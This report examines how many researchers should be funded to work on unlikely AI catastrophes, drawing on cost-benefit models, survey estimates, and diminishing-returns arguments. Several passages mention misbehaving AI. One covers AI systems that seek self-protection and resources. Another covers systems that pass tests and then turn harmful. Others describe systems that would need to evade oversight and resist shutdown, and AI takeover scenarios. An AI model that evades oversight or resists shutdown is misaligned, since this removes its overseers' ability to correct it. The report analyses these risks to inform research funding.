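# How Many Researchers Should Work on Low-Probability AI Risks, and How to Decide

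## What the question is and the terms needed to answer it

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of it deals with catastrophes, meaning human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human control over society. Many people who take these outcomes seriously still think them unlikely. Deciding how many researchers should work on such unlikely disasters is an allocation problem, much like the one governments face with asteroid strikes.

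Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of happening in the next thirty years and would kill a million people if it did. Nobody knows how hard it is to prevent. Ten people might be able to do it in two years, or ten thousand might work on it for forty years and fail. A problem has unknown difficulty when the effort it requires is uncertain by several factors of ten. A thousand able researchers could work on this one, but all of them have other useful things to do.

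The *expected value* of an uncertain prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 10,000 lives. If the thousand researchers together would cut the chance to 0.9%, the expected loss would fall to 9,000, so their work would save 1,000 lives in expectation, or one per researcher.

That average is a poor guide to whether the thousandth person should join. *Marginal value* is what one more researcher adds, given those already at work. The thousandth might save only a tenth of a life, because colleagues have already taken up the promising ideas. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the work. If engineers at AI companies would have saved 700 of the 1,000 lives anyway, by finding many of the same fixes for commercial reasons, the researchers' contribution is the other 300.

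*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative given up. If each of the thousand could save half a life by working on a known disease, moving them all would save 300 lives but give up 500. But if the first hundred account for 200 of those 300, they would save two lives each, against half a life elsewhere, and should move. The other nine hundred would save about a ninth of a life each and should stay where they are. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, uses opportunity cost to argue that extreme risks may be real but more urgent harms should come first, especially while researchers' resources are limited.

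### Whether, how many and when

In the invented case, somebody should work on the danger, but not everybody should. Arguments about AI risk often conflate these two claims, so a person who thinks the field is too large sounds like someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. A person could also accept the 1% probability and still think nobody should work on the danger, because they believe no work done now could change the outcome. If they are right, a researcher's marginal value is zero, however terrible the catastrophe.

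When to do the work is a separate question from whether to do it and how many people should. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, which the research group AI Impacts recorded in September 2019. He agreed that AI would at some point deserve "a fair bit of effort", but thought 2019 was too early for most of it because people would know more later. He also thought AI already took up far too large a share of the people who think seriously about the future. He wanted futurists to spread themselves over possible scenarios roughly in proportion to likelihood, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. His answers were therefore that AI deserves work, that fewer people should be doing it, and that most of it should happen later. Evidence against one of these answers would not refute the other two.

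### Who thinks the risk is small

In this report, a low-probability AI risk is a catastrophe from AI that the decision-maker gives a probability of roughly 0.1% to 10%. The definition has to refer to the decision-maker because informed people's estimates of the same risk differ by factors of thousands.

Some sceptics decline to give a number. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI, like electricity or the internet, will transform society over decades, and that people can keep it under control as a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developers' or users' intent with disastrous results, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Their main reason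 is that organisations require a system to prove reliable in small matters before trusting it with large ones, so a system that took instructions literally enough to cause deaths would fail the early tests. Some systems might behave well in testing and turn harmful later, which they treat as an engineering problem to be addressed with better detection and with defences outside the model, such as hardened infrastructure. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that controlling AI without aligning it, or first giving it the right goals, "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

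Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation now will reveal whether one happens within ten years. A speculative risk need not be small. The AI Futures Project expects much faster change, and its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects to creating such a category and then giving it low priority. The asteroid example tends to support this objection, since a 2% chance that measurement can settle is a good reason to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor do ask for more funding for research on AI's risks, and they want more of it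 spent on matters such as how attackers really use AI.

Their other, more fundamental objection is that the published probabilities of AI catastrophe are personal judgements without a sound basis. An insurer can estimate a probability from past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate one from an exact model of the deck. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither kind of basis for AI catastrophe. This objection applies to every calculation that starts from "a 1% chance", including the one above. But an agency must still decide how many researchers to fund. If it refuses to name a probability and pays for ten, it has still acted as if an eleventh were not worth the money.

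Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that a single project's AI might improve itself so fast that it could overpower the rest of the world. Robin Hanson's *What Core Argument?* (2008) put the growth this required at more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, far beyond what nearly all AI researchers or growth economists would have estimated. Yudkowsky replied that his argument would work as well if the growth took two years. Hanson's early estimate of the probability of such a takeover was about 1%, which he thought enough to justify precautions. That estimate excluded AI built by large companies or governments, arms races, and computer emulations of human brains. He put the risk from AI of every kind at between 1% and 50%, and attributed most of it to emulations.

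By 2023, in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by one project's AI at "much less than one percent". The scenario requires technical advances that come in very large jumps, improve abilities across the board and stay secret inside one project for a long time. Hanson considers each of these rare and the combination rarer still. The combined probability depends heavily on whether the conditions are linked. If three conditions each have a one-in-five chance and are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8%. If instead the first makes the second 60% likely, and the two together make the third 60% likely, the chance of all three is about 7%.

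The general press reported much higher estimates in 2026. The estimates below come from five sources. Two are Axios articles from September, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A third, Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), relays a BBC report. The other two are Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) and the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), a poll of people attending a meeting on existential risks.

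| Who | Date | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI scientist | By September 2026 | "Doom" | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI scientist | By September 2026 | Human extinction | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger, researcher at the AI company Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
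| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, range 5–95% |
| Nikola Jurkovic, AI safety researcher | November 2026 | Risk to humanity by 2030 | 50% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | By September 2026 | "Doom" | 99.99% |

The median answer in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, between Hanson's figures and most of these. The widest spread comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and forecasters with strong records estimated the chance of extinction from AI between 2023 and 2100. A commenter on the survey of AI safety leaders gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of the tournament answers as about one in a million and 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. The safety leaders are a selected group, as the write-up of their survey acknowledges, because few people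 make a career of working on a danger they consider negligible.

These figures measure different things. Some concern the death of every human being, and others include a future in which people survive without power. They also cover different periods, which can reverse their order when they are converted to annual rates. Spread evenly, Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, while the safety leaders' 25% by 2100 is about 0.4% a year, so the smaller total implies the higher annual risk. The same person also doesn't always give the same number. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of statements on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Hinton put the risk at more than 50% in 2024. Axios reported that Hinton has also said anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

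### A low risk this year and a higher one later

Few people expect the danger to be the same every year. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Systems would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. A person can therefore think, without contradiction, that this year's models are nearly harmless and that a later generation will be dangerous.

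Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% this year and doubles annually. In the sixth year it is 3.2%, which is roughly half of the six-year total of about 6%. A researcher who starts in the first year is therefore working mostly on risks from systems that do not exist yet and whose design may be unknown. Evidence from the years before 2020 can help show whether such work can be any good.

### Who did the early work

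Early work means AI safety research and field-building (recruiting, training and organising researchers) from 2000 to 2019, before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, came into wide use. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces its beginnings to a few people and two institutions. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, initially to build safe advanced AI. The institute later turned to the dangers such AI would pose, and in 2012 it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by which its mathematical research programme became known. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and Bostrom developed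 the idea further. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected the arguments of this period. The book's publicity and rapid progress in neural networks brought in more researchers and money, and researchers began to run experiments as well as develop theory.

Several of these people did not think the risk they were working on was improbable. Yudkowsky's "default scenario" was an AI that rapidly became superintelligent and had, at least potentially, nearly absolute power over the physical world. The risk seemed improbable mainly to outsiders. Burden et al. recount that the astronomer Martin Rees placed writers who expected runaway technological change at or beyond "the visionary fringe".

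### What models and history can each settle

A formal model shows what follows from a set of assumptions, but those assumptions have to come from elsewhere. Given the probability of a risk, the loss it would cause, a guess about how hard the problem is, and the value of the researchers' other work, the model gives the number of researchers beyond which adding another isn't worthwhile. It can also show which of these inputs affects the answer most.

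The historical record can supply some of these terms, because it contains predictions that people can compare with events and research results that later engineers either used or ignored. But we can't observe what would have happened without the early work, so any estimate of that remains an inference. The record is also nearly useless for checking the probability of an AI catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe between 2000 and now was 99% likely if the chance of one was 1%, and 99.99% likely if the chance was one in ten thousand, so it favours the smaller figure by a factor of only 1.01.

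## Cost-benefit models: how large a budget a small probability justifies

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose a million people would each pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $1 billion to save a hundred lives, or $10 million per life. Economists call this figure the *value of a statistical life*, and American agencies use roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

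In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the same value of $10 million per life to the risk that AI kills everyone. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't argue that 4% was the right amount.

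### Jones's model

One representative person stands for the whole of society. For a first period, ten years in the baseline case, this person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on reducing the risk. At the end of the period, a catastrophe either kills everyone or never happens. Its probability, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises. Survivors go on to a future worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to maximise

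u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction that consumption brings, and β discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar taken from consumption costs exactly as much satisfaction as it gains in expected survival. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, this condition becomes

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

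Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He assumes a risk of 1% over two decades. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 years of average American consumption at $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. A risk ten times smaller would give the same answer if spending were ten times as effective.

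Effectiveness should fall as spending grows, so the full model replaces the fixed 0.01 with a curve. Spending can remove only part of the risk (half in the baseline case). Spending a year's GDP removes half of that part, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. The table gives Jones's optimal spending for the baseline and for cases that change one assumption at a time.

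| Case | Optimal spending, % of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Catastrophe due in 5 years | 16.9 |
| Catastrophe due in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5 |

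More effective spending can lower the optimum as well as raise it, because a smaller budget then does most of the job.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. When the risk could go up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 12.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 33.1% figure is not the probability that the money would be wasted.

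The figures have barely changed since the March 2025 draft. Jones repeats the 8.3%, 8.1% and 33.1% in slides from August 2025. The final version is a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, and Jones still concludes in its abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

### The risk below which the best budget is zero

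In the full model, the first dollar does the most good. If even that dollar isn't worth spending, the best budget is zero. The curve for the risk is

δ(*x*) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−*ax*)],

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the removable share, and *a* measures how fast spending works. The first dollar therefore reduces the risk at the rate *a*φδ₀. Multiplying by *v*, the value of a life in years of consumption, gives the benefit of that dollar relative to its cost. Spending is worthwhile only if *a*φδ₀*v* is greater than 1, so the threshold is

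δ₀ = 1 / (*a*φ*v*).

In the baseline case, φ is 0.5. The value *v* is about 120 instead of 180, because an average person has fewer years left when the catastrophe arrives and because Jones discounts the future. The speed *a* is −10 × ln(1 − 0.5), or about 6.9, which Jones approximates as 5. Using 5 gives a threshold of about 0.3%, and using 6.9 gives about 0.24%. Jones notes that optimal spending is zero at a risk of 0.1%.

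The threshold depends heavily on the assumed effectiveness of spending. It rises to about 0.7% if a year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk, and falls to about 0.1% if a year's GDP removes 80%. The shape of the returns curve matters too. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, the first few researchers achieve so much that some spending is nearly always worthwhile.

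The March draft also has a problem that changes these results. Its baseline optimum is to spend 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or about $134,000 per person, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. But if avoiding a full percentage point is worth $100,000, avoiding a third of a point is worth only about $33,000, or about a quarter of the spending.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones uses ten years of GDP as the unit of income when he calculates how much spending reduces the risk, but one year of consumption when he values a life. This makes spending look ten times cheaper than it is. Using years throughout raises the threshold from 0.24% to about 2.4%, and the best budget at the baseline risk of 1% becomes zero. Spending would be worthwhile at that risk only if the first dollars were about 2.4 times as effective as Jones assumes.

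Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Nobody has measured this, so the spending could easily be that effective or much less so. The value of a statistical life comes from studies of wages and purchases, and the probability of catastrophe comes at least from surveys, but this assumption has no comparable source.

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York suggests in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that people knew what they were paying for during the pandemic, while the nature of an investment against AI catastrophe is less clear. Many of the proposed safety measures would also change how companies develop AI, so a society can't choose its safety budget separately from its pace of development. Lashkari also doubts the surveys, because wording and overconfidence affect people's answers.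 One alternative he mentions is to take a set of plausible probabilities and pick the action whose worst result across the set is best. That rule could lead to a larger budget than an average would, or to a smaller one if the set includes the possibility that safety spending does nothing.

More spending could even increase the risk. In a comment on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), one reader asks how much each dollar is supposed to reduce the risk. The reader notes that many people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the danger, and is very worried about what $100 billion a year would do. In Jones's model, by contrast, more spending always lowers the risk.

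### From dollars to researchers

One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), a Stanford business school article about Jones's work. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including salary, support staff and computing, that would pay for about 620,000 researchers. At $1 million each, it would pay for 310,000. Jones said in a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, was easy to justify. That would pay for 200,000 researchers at the lower cost, far more people than have ever worked on AI safety.

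These numbers are the most a society should be willing to pay, and only if money reduces the risk as well as the model assumes. It doesn't follow that 200,000 people could do useful work on the problem, or that enough supervisors exist to train them. If 2,000 people could achieve most of the risk reduction, the other 198,000 would add little. Some of the money might also be better spent on things other than research, such as inspections or protection against engineered viruses.

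The model also doesn't specify who pays. Judith Chevalier, an economist who commented on Jones's chapter, compares AI with asteroids in *Existential AI risk* (2025). She guesses that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence has halved an annual risk to the country of 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that saves an expected 4,000 or so American lives, at about $0.75 million each. Jones's figure over the same period is $7.5 million per life, so Americans seem to be spending much less on asteroids than his method would justify.

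Chevalier offers several explanations for the low spending on asteroids. People may value avoiding extinction less than the sum of the lives lost, or they may be unable to judge whether spending on such a small probability is adequate. Countries can also benefit from one another's spending without contributing, and apart from Europe, other countries spend almost nothing on asteroids. The low budget is therefore weak evidence that spending so little is right, but better evidence that no government will soon spend 8% of GDP on AI safety.

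### Counting only the people alive today

Some of the best-known arguments for preventing extinction depend on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. *Longtermists*, who give great weight to humanity's long-term future, often argue this way. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think a democratic government can't base its policy on that argument because, taken literally, it would require huge sacrifices from people now alive for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would refuse. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more than governments do now.

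They begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, which is more than half of a world population below nine billion. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

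Next they consider measures that cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and suppose these lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even at a low value of $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If all the benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion today. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. This share alone exceeds the cost, so the measures pass the cost-benefit test without counting any value for later generations or the rest of the world.

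Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 points is a judgement. They defend it by imagining many worlds that fit the evidence about ours and asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They find this plausible, and consider 0.5 points a better estimate. Even the 0.1 points are far more optimistic than Jones's model. At his baseline rate, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points, which is less than a twentieth of their figure. The comparison is rough, because their measures cover three dangers and his model covers only one.

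Most of the $400 billion would go to preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, so the whole set could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI part were useless. By the same arithmetic, the AI part alone must lower the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000, to be worth $10 billion. At $500,000 per person per year, that budget would employ 2,000 researchers for a decade.

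To justify their cost by saving American lives, the 2,000 researchers would need to remove about 1.5% of the risk of an AI catastrophe in that decade if the risk is 0.1%, and about 15% if it is 0.01%. If the risk is below 1 in 65,000, even removing it completely wouldn't save enough American lives to justify their cost. A person who accepts a 0.1% risk and still opposes the budget must therefore doubt that 2,000 people could remove about 1.5% of that risk, or think that they would save more lives doing something else.

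### Why a dangerous world lowers the value of one rescue

Those who do count future generations usually arrive at far larger budgets. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges their claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. He argues that the claim is weaker if the level of risk is high.

In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. With a risk of 20% per century, that is five centuries' worth. If somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the chance of survival rises by *fr*, and multiplying by *v*/*r* gives a benefit of *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and no reduction in this century's risk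 can be worth more than one century.

A one-point reduction in risk is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20%, and half a century when it is 2%. At the higher risk, the people saved this century will probably not have many descendants, because a later catastrophe will wipe humanity out.

Thorstad considers several ways to restore the astronomical value. One is that later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people will live better lives. If value grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth nearly 50,000 present centuries when the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. The most promising way is the *time of perils* hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon become permanently low, so surviving the present would secure a very long future. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis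 lacks good support.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies similar reasoning to published calculations, including one by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom supposed that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years, so reducing existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. The multiplication is correct, but it treats the reduction as a 1-in-100-million chance of securing the entire billion years. For humanity to have even that chance, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. The seemingly tiny improvement therefore requires risk per century to fall by a factor of about 100,000 and stay that low for ten million centuries.

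The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Thorstad re-examines a study of biological risks by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which spending $250 billion reduces the risk by 1%. In one of their three models, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50. The cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 if total existential risk is 20% per century, and to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the spending reduces biological risk in this century only. The best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life saved. The third mistake is to assume a large and steady future population, which could shrink according to demographic models.

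The budgets of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley still hold, because neither depends on a billion-year future. A 20% risk per century takes only a few per cent off the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, so saving that person's life is worth nearly as much as it would be without the risk. For a decision about the next 2,000 researchers, Thorstad's argument matters mainly to people who would reject them if only present lives counted, and who rely on the value of future generations to justify them.

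### Whether very small probabilities should count

Enormous stakes cause another difficulty. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a fabulous reward the next day. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying, but whatever tiny probability he gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Anyone who multiplies probabilities by values without limiting the values seems bound to pay.

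One answer is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and sets his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed one in ten thousand, roughly the chance that a healthy middle-aged man will die within the day, because such men ignore that risk. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has examined how such a rule could work. One obstacle is that whether a danger falls below the threshold can depend on how finely people divide it. A thousand routes to disaster, each with a probability of one in a million, all fall below Buffon's threshold, although together they make a risk of about one in a thousand.

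Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that refusing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits has worse implications than acting on them. Most people would trade a certain benefit for a very slightly lower chance of a vastly greater one, and then make the same kind of trade again. After enough trades, they would have a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. To avoid this result, they must either refuse a trade that looks good or deny that a series of improvements makes the last option better than the first.

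Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas reach a less one-sided conclusion in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They prove that every theory has at least one of three unattractive implications: that we should give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a huge one, that we should sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Ignoring small probabilities avoids giving in to the mugger but means accepting one of the other two implications.

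For most AI risks in the range of 0.1% to 10%, this dispute doesn't affect whether the danger counts, because even the bottom of the range is ten times Buffon's threshold. A mugger also can't exploit a calculation that includes only people alive today, because the stakes are limited to about eight billion lives. A 1-in-100-million chance of saving all of them is worth 80 lives in expectation, which justifies some budgets but not others.

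The dispute begins to matter below about 1 in 10,000, where it concerns the chance that a particular effort makes the difference. The 2,000 researchers together need to lower the risk by 1 in 65,000, which is already below Buffon's threshold. On average, each has about a 1-in-130-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is still above Monton's threshold. Kosonen argues that people should apply such a threshold to their combined effort, because otherwise each member of a large group could dismiss their own contribution and the group would do nothing about a danger they all thought worth preventing.

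## Diminishing returns: what one more researcher adds

An average chance of 1 in 130 million per researcher could come from 2,000 equal contributions, or from a few large ones followed by almost nothing. The case for hiring a 2,001st researcher is stronger if the contributions are equal. Models of research usually assume *diminishing returns*, in which each added researcher contributes less than the one before. With logarithmic returns, a common version, going from 10 researchers to 20 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

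### A problem of unknown difficulty

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns to effort from uncertainty about a problem's difficulty. In his model, effort achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold, where it solves the problem completely. For some problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, people don't know even roughly where the threshold lies. He counts a problem as this uncertain if no tenfold range of effort has more than about a 30% chance of containing the threshold.

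Suppose the threshold lies between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, where a researcher-year is one person's full-time work for a year. That range covers four factors of ten. If each is equally likely to contain the threshold, each has a 25% chance, which passes the test. Call the lower end *a*, the upper end *b*, and the total effort so far *x*. The chance that *x* is enough is

ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*),

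where ln is the natural logarithm. A doubling of effort adds ln 2 / ln 10,000, or about 7.5 percentage points, wherever in the range it starts. One more researcher-year adds about

1 / (*x* × ln(*b*/*a*)),

which is proportional to 1/*x*.

| Researcher-years so far | Chance of success by then | Added by one more year, seen from the start | Added by one more year, if all work so far has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
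| 100 | 25% | 0.11 points | 0.14 points |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.011 points | 0.022 points |
| 10,000 | 75% | 0.0011 points | 0.0043 points |

The last column is higher because failure rules out the easier possibilities and makes the remaining ones more likely. After 10,000 years of work without success, the next year is four times as promising as it seemed at the start, but still about 33 times less promising than the year after the first 100.

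A person with no idea of the problem's scale would get a similar result. Cotton-Barratt shows that such a person's beliefs follow a Pareto distribution, under which one more unit of effort adds a constant divided by *x*. He treats an even spread of beliefs across the range as an approximation, which in his illustration is wrong by little more than a factor of two over the middle of the range. The calculation also assumes that a solution exists. If there is only a 40% chance of that, the figures in the second and third columns fall to 40% of their size.

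Someone else would probably solve a solvable problem eventually, so extra work mostly brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt applies this to fusion, with spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. On these figures, each extra dollar brings about $22 of benefit. For a catastrophe, however, finding a solution a year sooner adds value only if the danger would have arrived in that year.

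### From one problem to a whole field

Cotton-Barratt's *Theory behind logarithmic returns* extends the argument to fields that, like AI safety, contain many problems. Suppose ten problems take one researcher-year each, ten take 10, ten take 100 and ten take 1,000. The easiest ten take 10 researcher-years in total, the next ten take 100, then 1,000, then 10,000. Each time total effort grows about tenfold, the field solves ten more problems. In such a field, the logarithm describes what researchers achieve as well as what a funder should expect beforehand.

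The argument holds only if the problems' difficulties are spread evenly over several factors of ten, hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and no single discovery outweighs all the others. AI safety may not meet the last condition. If most of the danger comes from one unsolved problem, such as how to control systems more capable than their developers, the single-problem model fits better.

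Researchers don't always know which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt simulated a field whose members split their effort equally among 100 problems. The problems are equally valuable, and each is 5% harder than the one before. The researchers solve 16 problems with 200 units of effort, 58 with 1,000 and 81 with 2,000. Under logarithmic returns, marginal value would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units. In the simulation it falls by a factor of only 1.4, because people who finish one problem can help with the few that remain. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this slower decline matters much in practice, since more work on a field usually turns up more questions.

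Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) uses data on drug approvals, experience curves (the fall in a product's cost as its makers gain practice), quality of life and the history of research. Quality of life depends on much besides research. Experience curves typically show cost falling by a fixed percentage with each doubling of output, so the gains are logarithmic when measured in percentages but not in dollars. These are also areas where effort paid off, so they can't be used to estimate how often it achieves nothing. He recommends the logarithm only as a first approximation in his overview of the series, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*.

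In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns for science. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested it on publications in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The law held except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. Under a square-root law, four times the effort yields twice the output, so marginal value falls more slowly than the 1/*x* of a logarithmic law. This could matter for AI safety, which is a young field.

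### Dividing researchers among several risks

Suppose several risks compete for a fixed number of researchers. Let *p* be the probability of one of them, *S* the stakes, and *T* its tractability, the share of the risk that a doubling of effort removes. With logarithmic returns, one more researcher on that risk is worth an amount proportional to

*p* × *S* × *T* / *x*.

If one more researcher would add more value on one risk than on another, moving a researcher from the second risk to the first does some good. Such moves stop helping when one more researcher would add the same value on every risk, which happens when the number of researchers on each risk is proportional to its probability × stakes × tractability.

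Suppose 1,000 researchers are divided among three equally grave, equally tractable risks in proportion to their probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The probabilities add up to 11.1%, so the most likely risk gets 10/11.1 of the researchers, or about 901. The others get about 90 and 9.

If each researcher works for ten years, and each risk has the four-factor range of difficulty above, the three groups have a 74%, 49% and 24% chance of success. Together they remove an expected 7.9 percentage points of risk. Putting everyone on the largest risk would remove 7.5 points, and dividing them equally among the three risks would remove 7.0. Even large departures from the best division therefore lower the total fairly little. The nine people on the smallest risk are still in the right place, because they remove 0.024 points there and would add only 0.011 points to the reduction if they joined the 901.

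The effort *x* includes past work. If earlier researchers had spent 10,000 researcher-years on the largest risk and none on the others, the best division of the 1,000 newcomers would be about 802, 180 and 18.

The shape of the returns curve changes the division far more than it might seem to.

| How marginal value falls as effort grows | 10% risk | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As 1/√*x* (square-root returns) | 990 | 10 | 0.1 |
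| As 1/*x* (logarithmic returns) | 901 | 90 | 9 |
| As 1/*x*² | 706 | 223 | 71 |

*How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* discusses Robin Hanson's argument that attention should be spread more evenly than the probabilities, because the first people to study a scenario can make the easiest discoveries. Diminishing returns justify this only if they diminish faster than logarithmically. If a young field has square-root returns, which diminish more slowly, attention should be less even than the probabilities.

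### Why the smallest risk always gets someone

As effort approaches zero, 1/*x* grows without limit, so at least a small amount of effort on any risk is worthwhile. A fourth risk with a probability of one in 100,000 would get 0.09 of a researcher, or about half a day a week. In Jones's model, optimal spending can be zero because the first dollar has a limited benefit, which may be smaller than the cost.

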